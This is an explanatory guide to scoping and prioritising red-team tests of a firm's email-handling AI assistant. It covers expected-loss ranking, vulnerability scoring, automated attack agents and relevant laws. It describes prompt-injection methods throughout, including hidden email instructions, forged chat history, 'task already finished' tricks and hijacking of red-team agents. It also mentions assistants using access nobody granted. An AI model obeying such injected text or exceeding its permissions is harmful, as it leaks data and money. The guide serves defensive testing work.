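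The newest version of EPSS, released in June 2026, may do better than either study suggests. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the model's ranking score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.025. The company trains the model, so it is evaluating its own work. The company also points out that a firm fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have to fix over half of all published flaws.

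Anthropic's April 2026 security guide recommends patching everything in KEV first and using EPSS to rank the rest, according to O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*. The evidence supports this for the firm's mail server and other ordinary software.

### NIST's database now covers less

Many firms get their severity scores from the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Until this year, NIST tried to analyse every CVE, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would now do this only for priority entries. According to SecurityWeek, these are flaws listed in KEV and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government defines as critical. NIST still lists the others in the database, but labels them lowest priority.

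NIST made the change because it could not keep up with CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record, but its backlog still grew. It has moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

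A young AI library that no federal agency uses might now get no analysis from NIST until attackers have exploited it. The firm can request one by email, but it will more often rely on a score from the software's maker. Outside scores already mattered before the change. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed them, CVSS caught one of the 40 flaws instead of five. A red team should record who assigned each score and should not treat a missing score as a low one.

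### Why AI weaknesses fit these tools badly

A hidden instruction may fail 99 times and then succeed, but CVSS does not measure success rate. In version 3, its Attack Complexity metric can only be low or high, so an attack that works once in three tries can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand.

EPSS can only score flaws that have a CVE, which excludes most prompt injection. SSVC works better because a team can answer its questions about any weakness, but its labels are still designed for flaws that someone can fix, and there is no patch for hidden instructions.

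HackerOne's *CTEM for AI Systems* criticises CVSS for giving the same score to a flaw in a public chatbot and in an internal tool with ten users. This is true of the basic score, though CVSS also has optional environmental measures that let a firm adjust for the importance of the affected system. These measures aren't enough for an agent, because the severity of a flaw also depends on what the agent can do. A hidden instruction is a nuisance if the example assistant can only summarise email, but it can cause a serious leak if the assistant can search contracts and send messages.

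### A working rule

A red team can rank AI weaknesses and ordinary ones on the same list by estimating, for a fixed period such as a year:

expected loss = chance that someone tries × chance that at least one attempt succeeds × harm

Threat reports help the team estimate how likely someone is to try an attack, and its own tests help it estimate how often the attack would succeed. The team estimates the harm by working backward from the outcomes the owner fears.

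The middle term needs some arithmetic, because attackers rarely stop after one try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, two in a row both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

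If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The same formula shows that a short test can miss an attack that works. If an attack works 1% of the time, a team that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing it fail every time.

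The rule counts the harm only once, which suits a leaked contract because a second leak adds little harm. For a fraud that can be repeated, the team should instead multiply the harm of one fraud by the expected number of successes, *n* × *p*.

### When attempts are not independent

Hellsten and colleagues use this formula to extend the 30-day EPSS estimate to a year, which turns a score of 5% into about 46%. They call their assumption of a constant rate naive, and it can make the yearly estimate too high or too low.

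When the success rate differs between targets, the formula overestimates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed at least once. In an extreme case, one assistant in 100 always obeys a certain hidden instruction and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but 500 attempts on one randomly chosen assistant have only a 1% chance of producing any success, not the 99% that the formula gives.

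Anthropic's September tests of Claude Opus 5, described earlier, show a milder version of this. The table compares the number of scenarios where the attacker succeeded at least once with the number the formula predicts from the average rate.

| Test | Success per attempt | Tries per scenario | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker, no safeguards | 2.68% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
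| Coding, earlier attacker, with safeguards | 0.39% | 200 | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Web browser, no safeguards | 2.09% | 10 | 21 of 110 | 7 of 110 |

Successes clustered in the easier scenarios, so the formula overestimated each time. A red team can avoid most of this error by measuring the rate separately for each attack on the firm's own assistant.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when the attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then better than earlier ones. That chance also depends on where the attempts take place. An attacker who sends 500 strange emails to the accounts department will probably be noticed, so only the attempts made before someone reacts count. If the firm blocks the sender after 20 emails, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time per attempt has only an 18% chance of working at least once. But an attacker who builds a similar assistant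 can fail hundreds of times in private and send the firm only the version that worked, so limits on incoming mail help much less.

### What moves up when attacks get cheaper

Repeated attempts increase the overall chance of success most for attacks with a low success rate. When an attacker goes from 10 attempts to 500, an attack that works 1% of the time becomes ten times as likely to succeed at least once. An attack that works 20% of the time already has an 89% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, so further attempts add little.

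Minor flaws should rank higher if an attacker can chain them together. Most scoring systems rate each flaw separately, so a chain of three low-scoring flaws looks harmless. The SANS Internet Storm Center argues that a flaw rated 6.5 that criminals use in ransomware chains is more dangerous than one rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks.

A chain of vulnerabilities should rank higher if the attacker keeps their progress when a step fails. Suppose an attack needs three steps, each with a 20% chance of success, so that a single run through all three works 0.8% of the time. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, ten runs give about an 8% chance of success. If the attacker can instead try each step ten times without losing progress, the chance is 71%. The goals that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call enablers, such as a lasting foothold, therefore deserve a higher rank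 than their immediate damage suggests. The team should rank the whole chain as one entry, then look for the step that is easiest to remove.

Finally, flaws that were protected mainly by being tedious to exploit move up the ranking, because tedium does little to deter a model. A team can find them by checking its old list for entries it ranked low because it assumed nobody would bother to exploit them.

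### What should stay where it is

A weakness behind a working hard barrier should not move up the ranking. If the mail tool refuses every recipient outside an approved list, the success rate for sending a contract to a stranger is zero, even over 500 attempts. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* recommends dividing networks into separate parts, filtering outgoing connections and requiring more than a password to log in. These measures make attacks harder but do not always stop them, so the team should test a barrier before relying on it in the ranking.

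Attacks limited by something other than labour should also keep roughly the same expected loss. A developer who wants to sabotage the system prompt already has the access and gains little from a better model. A leaked contract does the same harm however little work the attack took. These entries may still rank lower as the expected losses from others rise.

### Ranking five weaknesses of the example assistant

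All the numbers below are invented, and a real team would use its own. "Before" means an attacker who works mostly by hand, and "after" means one with a capable AI model. The period is one year.

| Weakness | Chance someone tries, before → after | Success per attempt | Attempts, before → after | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer edits the system prompt to divert payments | 4% → 4% | 90% | 1 → 1 | $600,000 |
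| The clerk approves an invoice with a false account number | 60% → 60% | 5% | 5 → 20 | $100,000 |
| The attachment software has a known flaw that used to take a specialist two weeks to exploit | 5% → 40% | 80% | 1 → 1 | $300,000 |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send out a contract | 20% → 20% | 1% | 10 → 500 | $400,000 |
| Three minor flaws together expose company documents: an open test machine, a weak password and an access key with too many rights | 20% → 20% | 20% for each step | 1 → 10 at each step | $500,000 |

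For the hidden instruction, the loss before, with 10 attempts, is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^10) × $400,000, or about $7,600. With 500 attempts, it is about $79,500. The other rows work the same way, except that the calculation for the chain multiplies the chances for its three steps.

| Weakness | Expected loss before | Rank before | Expected loss after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer edits the system prompt | $21,600 | 1 | $21,600 | 5 |
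| False account number | $13,600 | 2 | $38,500 | 4 |
| Attachment software | $12,000 | 3 | $96,000 | 1 |
| Hidden instruction | $7,600 | 4 | $79,500 | 2 |
| Chain of minor flaws | $800 | 5 | $71,100 | 3 |

The dishonest developer drops from first to last, although that risk hasn't changed. The false invoice drops two places while its expected loss nearly triples. A firm that looked only at ranks might mistakenly cut back its checks on invoices.

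The red team also shouldn't automatically test whatever ranks highest. The attachment flaw is known and has a fix, so the firm should install it this week without waiting for a demonstration. The team's time is better spent on the hidden instruction and the chain, because it doesn't yet know how well the safeguards against them work. If the firm restricts the mail tool to approved recipients and the team can't bypass the restriction, the hidden instruction drops to near the bottom of the list.

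### What if the inputs are wrong?

The team can check the order by changing one input at a time and leaving the rest alone.

| Change to the "after" inputs | New expected loss | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that someone tries the attachment flaw is 30%, not 40% | $72,000 | 2, down from 1 |
| The hidden instruction works 0.5% of the time, not 1% | $73,500 | Still 2 |
| The hidden instruction works 0.1% of the time | $31,500 | 4, down from 2 |
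| The clerk approves 10% of false invoices, not 5% | $52,700 | Still 4 |
| The attacker has to restart the chain after every failure | $7,700 | 5, down from 3 |

Halving the success rate of the hidden instruction hardly matters, because at least one of 500 attempts will nearly always succeed either way. Measuring that rate precisely would therefore waste the team's time. Whether an attacker can keep progress in the chain matters much more, and the team can find out in an afternoon by taking over the test machine and seeing whether anyone removes it.

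Several inputs will be wrong at once. If each of the five expected losses could be twice as high or half as high, the attachment flaw would still rank above the dishonest developer. Any other pair could swap places if their errors went in opposite directions, and the top three are effectively tied.

### Are these numbers false precision?

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as $79,500 looks precise but comes from multiplying guesses. If two of the inputs are each three times too high, the result is nine times too high. Even trained people with a detailed manual disagree about scores. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users whose ratings differed from one another's, and sometimes from their own earlier ratings of the same flaw.

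A team has to make these guesses anyway. If it spends two weeks on email and none on the test machine, it has judged email more important, and nobody can correct that judgment if the team never writes down its reasons. When the numbers are written down, the developer who runs the test machine can say that the 20% is far too low, and the team can see which guesses are worth checking. But the team should discard the dollar figures once it has used them and report groups instead: three weaknesses to deal with first, then the invoices, then the developer.

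The main alternative is to rank vulnerabilities by the worst credible harm, ignoring probability. CERT/CC's draft SSVC table for AI agents defines its impact levels this way. The highest level covers a compromise that would threaten the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure. This approach suits new kinds of attack, for which any probability would be close to a guess. It is also harder to manipulate, since nobody can move an inconvenient vulnerability down the list by calling it unlikely.

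In the example, however, ranking by harm alone puts the dishonest developer first and the attachment flaw fourth, though attackers are ten times as likely to try the flaw and the firm could fix it this week. This method also still requires a judgment about probability, because someone has to decide which disasters are "credible". Many entries would tie, because anyone who gains control of the assistant can reach much the same documents.

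Expected loss doesn't show whether the firm could survive an attack. A 1% chance of losing $40 million and an 80% chance of losing $500,000 both have an expected loss of $400,000, but only the first might close the firm. The team should rank attacks by expected loss, then add to its list any credible attack that the firm could not survive, however low it ranks. For the example assistant, that might be a single payment large enough to empty the firm's account. The team would check that the bank enforces a payment limit, even if the team thinks the clerk would almost certainly notice such a payment.

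## What should the written scope contain?

The firm that runs the example assistant now has a ranked list of weaknesses to examine, but it still has to agree with its red team on what the testers may do, on which machines, and what result would count as a failure. They should put this in writing, because a tester who guesses wrong can break a live system or spend a week proving something both sides already accept.

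*AI pentest scoping playbook*, a practitioner's guide by Devansh, recommends a document of 10 to 20 pages and lists more than 80 questions to answer before writing it. Many of those questions are about how the system is built, which the team's map already covers. The decisions themselves fit on one page, which a manager is more likely to read before signing.

### Harms and attackers

The scope should begin with the harms. Majumdar and colleagues want a system's owners to state what it must never do, since this often reveals unstated assumptions. For the example assistant, the firm might list a contract reaching someone who shouldn't have it and a payment going to the wrong account. "Test the assistant for prompt injection" would be a poor substitute, because it specifies a technique and leaves the testers to decide what matters.

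The scope should also describe the attackers. Google's AI red team starts each exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). The scope should then specify where each attacker starts. For example, the firm can give the testers control of a mailbox set up as a supplier's instead of making them break into one. This leaves the break-in untested, but the firm couldn't fix a supplier's mailbox anyway, and the testers gain several days to test what it can fix. Similarly, when an attack needs internal access, Google's conventional red team may gain that access for the AI specialists.

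### The model alone or the whole system

Fabian, who directs Google's red teams, says that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only after a model becomes part of a product and can act. Fabian gives no count, but *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes an example from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which testers examined a bank's chatbot before its release. They found an exposed interface that let them take control of the database server. They also found that the application accepted the chat history from the user's side without checking it. They added false messages that seemed to come from the system, and the model treated them as genuine and made unauthorized changes to accounts.

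A test of the model alone would have missed both flaws. A conventional test of the website might have found the unchecked history, but without involving the model, it wouldn't have shown that someone could use that history to change accounts. This is a single case that Mandiant chose to publish, and the chatbot had low to moderate security.

Testing the model by itself is still worth some time. It takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so the firm can use it to compare two versions before switching. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to test both the model and the whole system, but think current practice concentrates too much on the model. For the example assistant, nearly all the effort should go to the whole system, because the provider has presumably tested the model and nobody else will test the firm's mail tool.

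### How much the testers should know

| Access | What the testers get | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The assistant's email address and public information | Learning what a stranger can discover, and whether anyone notices |
| User | A clerk's login | Imitating a stolen login or an honest mistake |
| Insider | The system prompt, tool descriptions, settings, code and logs | Finding as many weaknesses as possible in a short time |
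| Model internals | The model's internal calculations, and a version with fewer safeguards | Judging what the model could do if its safeguards failed |

Giving testers only an outsider's access is the most realistic option, but it wastes time. Inside knowledge partly makes up for their having two weeks when a criminal can take months. Hiding the system prompt from them also achieves little if the firm expects outsiders to discover it, as OWASP advises. However, some findings will then depend on facts no outsider could know, so the team should note what knowledge each attack used and repeat the most serious attacks without the inside knowledge.

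Only the model's developer can provide access to its internals. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models must give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures. An evaluator who sees only the finished product can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it and refuses to use it.

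The code also sets out how hard testers should try. Their methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers can do this by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training.

### People and automated agents

In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode described an agent that plans and runs attacks by itself. In their case study, an operator typed the aims in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them, graded the replies and sorted the results by severity. It covered 68 goals with 674 attacks, making 7,727 attempts in about three hours.

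The 85% success rate that they report needs care. It equals 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but their own breakdown shows fewer successes:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model fully complied | 401 | 59.5% |
| The model partly complied | 20 | 3.0% |
| The model refused | 253 | 37.5% |

Full and partial compliance account for 421 findings, so the other 152 must come from attacks that the model refused. The number of findings rated "low" is also 152. A firm that read only the headline would think the model much weaker than the results show.

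The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is also only partly tested. Dheekonda and colleagues timed the three hours with the agent but didn't time people doing the same job, and they acknowledge that they never compared the agent's choices with an expert's. They say a full assessment takes days, and they don't give a financial cost. The three hours also covered only text from a chat model, which didn't require building a copy of a firm's systems first.

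People also need to check the grading. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can invent results or overrate them. Their system lets a person correct any grade. They also leave people to decide what to test and how much risk to accept.

An industry article from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends using agents to search constantly and broadly and to catch old mistakes that return, while human researchers follow up promising leads. This would work well for the example assistant, with agents varying the wording of hidden instructions overnight and people working out during the day what an intruder on the test machine could reach.

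False invoices need a different kind of test, one that measures whether a clerk notices them. The team can mix some into a practice queue of drafts. The firm should tell the clerks beforehand that such tests happen, and the team should report results for the department without naming anyone. Otherwise, the clerks may learn to hide their mistakes.

### What counts as a finding, and when to stop

The team should define a finding before the first attack. It can fill the test system with fake contracts, each with its own hidden mark, and count a finding when a contract arrives in a mailbox that shouldn't have it. If the model tries to send a contract but the mail tool rejects the request, the team records a blocked attempt. Fifty wordings of an attack that exploit the same gap count as one finding, because one repair would stop them all.

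The team also needs rules for when to stop. Suppose the firm cares about any single attack that works at least 1% of the time. By the formula used for the ranking, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. After 300 failures, the team can reasonably drop that wording, though another might still work. For attackers that learn from failure, a fixed budget is simpler, such as 500 attempts per route. The team should also stop once it has shown that a route works and measured how often, because looking for cleverer versions takes time from routes nobody has tried.

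### Systems that belong to someone else

A firm can authorize attacks only on what it controls. Google's red team limits itself to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. The example assistant depends on a model provider, a cloud company and the owner of the tool server, and the firm can't authorize the testers to attack any of them.

The simplest solution is to ask the supplier, which may agree in writing or offer a test account. If the tool server's owner refuses, the team can still test with its own copy of the server, as described earlier. The team can also examine everything the firm sends out. Devansh warns that firms assume a well-known provider's model is secure and then put personal data in its input or act on its output without checking.

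For parts the team is not allowed to test, the firm can ask for a recent test report and record what it could not verify. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm can ask for notice of changes and a right to see test results. If a supplier offers nothing, the firm should treat that supplier as already compromised in its threat model and send it as little data as possible.

Thousands of hostile emails sent to the rented model can look like abuse to its provider, which might suspend the account. If the live assistant uses the same account, a suspension could stop the accounts department's work. The team should therefore get the provider's permission and use a separate account.

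### The test as a risk

An automated red-team tool has the same weakness as the assistant it attacks, because its model also reads text that other people wrote. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 popular open-source tools that carry out attacks with little or no human help. They assumed an attacker who controlled only the system under test and wanted to harm the testers. This attacker could turn the agent against other targets in all 12 tools, and in 10 of them could also get from the tool's working environment to the operator's own machine in some form. Using the leading models of the time did not prevent this.

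Pasquini and colleagues work for Cracken, which sells a competing product, so they have an interest in finding faults. But they switched on the tools' optional protections before testing, so careless set-up doesn't explain the results. Although a firm won't set traps in its own test system, a copy of the assistant's inbox may contain email from real strangers, and an intruder may already be on a machine that the team examines. Pasquini and colleagues say the same protections also limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

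The testers should assume that the agent will misbehave, and they should limit what it can reach. It should run its commands in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys and is separate from the testers' machines and from the program that controls the agent. A filter outside the agent's control should allow connections only to approved addresses. The testers should treat every file the agent brings back as hostile, including its reports. They should carry over as little of its memory as possible from one job to the next, because nobody yet has a reliable automatic way to detect a poisoned memory.

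The scope should also say who may see the results. In Dheekonda and colleagues' case study, the target, the attacker and the judge all ran on one outside hosting service. That hardly matters when the target is a public model, but a log of successful attacks on the example assistant would show anyone who read it how to steal from the firm.

Google requires a detailed activity log of each exercise. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the log protects live systems and the testers, helps defenders tell the exercise from a real attack, and lets both sides compare what the defenders noticed with what they missed. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

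Whenever agents are running, someone must be able to stop the test without asking permission. The test should stop automatically if an agent tries to reach an unapproved address, touches real customer data or stops producing a log. If defenders see activity that isn't in the log, they should treat it as a real attack. The scope should name who can approve a restart, since OpenAI resumed its evaluations days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

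### What should reopen the scope

Devansh criticises firms that test once before launch and then retrain the model weekly, add plug-ins monthly and update documents daily. Few firms could afford a full test after each change, but a firm can match the size of the retest to the size of the change.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The saved attacks, then a day of new ones developed against the new version |
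| The assistant gets a new tool or source of content | Every route on the map that passes through it |
| Someone widens a permission or adds to the list of approved recipients | The limit itself, and any harm that it used to prevent |
| Someone publishes an attack on a component the firm uses | That attack, on the test copy, within days |
| The firm repairs a weakness | The original attack, variations on it, and the ordinary work that the repair might have disrupted |

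Providers don't always announce small updates, so an agent can run the saved attacks every week. A clean result shows only that the old attacks still fail. The scope should also have an expiry date, because attackers can improve even if the assistant stays the same.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial tests. A model has systemic risk if its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. These requirements apply only to providers of such models, which the European Commission describes as a small number of companies.

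The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

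The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to let independent outsiders assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems, so a provider can follow it fully without anyone testing what a customer has connected to the model.

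Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

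The Illinois audit checks whether the developer follows the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the audit is not a red-team test, because the law doesn't require the auditor to attack anything. The law's threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

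Neither law requires the firm in the example to test its assistant, because the firm only rents a model. Data protection law may still apply to the test if the copy contains real people's details, which is another reason to use invented details.

### A one-page scope for the example assistant

This scope assumes that the firm has already limited the mail tool to approved recipients. Two testers have ten working days each.

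| Decision | What the firm and the red team agree |
|---|---|
| Harms | A contract reaches the wrong person; a payment goes to the wrong account; the assistant uses access that nobody gave it |
| Attackers | A stranger with the email address; someone controlling a supplier's mailbox; someone using the clerk's login; an intruder on the developers' test machine or the tool server; the assistant itself, with no attacker |
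| Included | A copy of the assistant with invented mail, contracts and suppliers; its notes, document index and tools; the test machine; a stand-in for the tool server; clerks' checks on practice drafts |
| Knowledge | Insider access, with the most serious attacks repeated as an outsider |
| Effort, in tester-days | Hidden instructions and the recipient limit, 6; the chain of minor flaws, 5; false invoices, 3; tool server stand-in, 2; notes and documents over several sessions, 2; tasks the assistant can't finish by permitted means, 1; unplanned leads, 1 |
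| Finding | A marked contract reaches a mailbox that shouldn't have it; a clerk approves a false draft; the assistant uses a planted password |
| Stopping | 300 failures for a fixed attack; 500 attempts per route for an attacker that adapts; a proven route; the end of day ten |
| Safety | Disposable machines, no live keys, approved addresses only, a protected log, and a named person who can stop everything |
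| Reporting | Serious findings the same day; the rest within a week |
| Reopening | Any change in the table above; otherwise after six months |

| Excluded | Reason | What the firm does instead |
|---|---|---|
| The live assistant | A mistake could send a real contract or payment | Tests the copy |
| The known flaw in the attachment software | A fix exists | Installs it this week and checks that it worked |
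| A dishonest developer | It has the lowest expected loss on the ranked list, and a test would show little that the firm doesn't know | Has a second person approve each change to the system prompt |
| The provider's and cloud company's own machines | The firm can't authorize an attack on them | Asks for test reports and records its assumptions |
| The real tool server | Its owner hasn't agreed | Uses the stand-in and limits what the assistant sends |
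| Hidden triggers from the model's training | The firm can't inspect the training data | Asks the provider how it checks the data |
| Copying the model | The provider owns it and bears the loss | Nothing |
| The bank's systems | They belong to the bank | Confirms that the bank enforces a payment limit |

The list of approved recipients needs particular attention during the six days on hidden instructions because it has to include suppliers. An attacker who controls one supplier's mailbox might receive another supplier's contract without breaking the limit.

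Excluding the live assistant is the riskiest choice, because a copy can differ from it unintentionally. One forgotten permission on the live system could create a vulnerability that tests of the copy would miss. A developer should therefore compare the two systems' settings, permissions and model versions on the first and last days of testing, and the team should list every difference in its report.

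## How can a red team tell what its scope missed?

A red team can report many findings without having looked in many places, because many of the findings may be the same attack in different words. In November, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether finding more successful attacks leads to a safer agent. They ran three attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. Two were published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which write hidden instructions and learn from the ones that work. The researchers built the third themselves. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tried three new kinds of attack on each copy, in 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The last column shows how many tasks the most successful new attack hijacked.

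| Attack tool | Practice tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| The researchers' own tool | 71% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 |

Training on the attacks PISmith found left the model easier to hijack than training on the much smaller set RL-Hammer found. He et al. repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and PISmith's set gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. The effect may be small, though, because the gap in the three additional cases was only one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith's set gave the stronger defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on them,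 so the counts would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues think the two published tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. To check, they had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and condensed the descriptions into a growing list. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks that the tools had never seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds. The researchers' own tool, which is rewarded for techniques not yet on its list, reached about 0.60. Nobody has compared the grader's scores with human judgement, and the tools also collected different numbers of attacks, so repetition may not be the only cause. But the researchers' tool collected the most attacks and gave the best defence,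 so collecting many attacks does no harm if they are varied.

In June, much the same group had compared an untrained model with one whose training included RL-Hammer's attacks, most of which followed two templates (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family of them it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a similar result at Anthropic, where training a model to recognise hidden instructions in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in. The example assistant's red team should therefore test what happens when the clerk pastes a supplier's email into a request, and repeat the test after each model update.

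### Success rates and distinct flaws

A team can avoid some of this by counting distinct flaws as well as successes. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system from Google. A flaw counted as distinct if it had a new combination of harm, method and entry point. When the system only refined attacks that already looked promising, 45.5% of its tests succeeded and it found 24 distinct flaws. When it only explored, 40.0% succeeded and it found 81. When it did both, it found 96.

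The two measures can also rank defences differently. A defence called MELON barely lowered the system's success rate, from 52.4% to 51.0%, but Damianakis and Psounis note that it removed 18.8% of the distinct flaws. PI-Guard lowered the success rate to 42.0% but removed only 12.5% of the flaws. A firm that chose between these defences by success rate alone would pick PI-Guard, which leaves more flaws in place.

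### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a team tries an attack *n* times and it never works. If its true success rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than this. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

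| Tries without a success | The true rate could still be | Chance that an attacker with 500 tries then succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | 10% |

Under the example scope, testers drop a fixed attack after 300 failures. That is a sensible way to divide up two weeks, but an attack that succeeds 1% of the time could still fail 300 times in a row.

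Even this bound is usually too optimistic, because it covers only the attack that the team tried. In He, Wang and colleagues' tests of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, one kind of fixed attack failed all 420 times against the unprotected model, so by the rule its true success rate is probably below 0.7%. Another kind of fixed attack succeeded 28.6% of the time. An attacker that kept rewriting its text, for up to 248 tries per task, hijacked the same model in 28 of 40 tasks.

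A red team may also miss vulnerabilities because its tools are too weak. Against recent agents, older automated tools succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests, while Google's system succeeded in up to 54.1% of its own. The older tools had a harder job, since Google's system could also choose the harm and the user's request. Still, before a team trusts a test that finds no vulnerabilities, it should check that its tools can break something, for example by removing one safeguard from the test copy and seeing whether the attacks start to work.

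The bound can also mislead in the other direction if a team uses it as an estimate. After 20 clean tries on one attack route, the rule allows a success rate of up to 15%. A team that ranked the route by that 15% would place it above a route with a measured rate of 5%, only because it had tested the first route less. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn about this kind of mistake in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and advise that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They would combine the new result with what the team already knows. For example, if closely similar attacks had worked once in 1,000 tries, adding 300 clean tries would give an estimate of about one in 1,300.

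### What two teams' overlap can show

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team has found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all flaws, its 15 findings are a quarter of the total, which must be about 60:

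total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 vulnerabilities, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. With 3 shared findings instead of 5, the estimated total would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38.

Damianakis and Psounis provide figures that can test the formula against a known answer. They label each successful attack with one of 34 techniques from a published list. Their tool succeeded with 31 techniques, three other tools together succeeded with 28, and 25 were common to both. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35, which is close to the true total of 34. But this was an easy case, because the tools together found every technique on the list. The labels also couldn't identify any technique missing from the list.

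With real teams the estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the easy flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 18 flaws and 10 of those are found by both, so the formula estimates about 32 flaws in total. The teams know of 26 and conclude that about six are left, when the true number is 74.

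*STAR* (2024), a study of how to direct human red teamers, observes that they drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms make the drift worse. Two teams with the same training, tools and catalogue will therefore search in much the same way. The firm gets a better estimate from teams that differ, such as a conventional security company and a group of accountants. However, it must not give them separate areas to search, because that would reduce the overlap between their findings and make the estimated total too high. The estimate will also be too high if the teams describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices the match.

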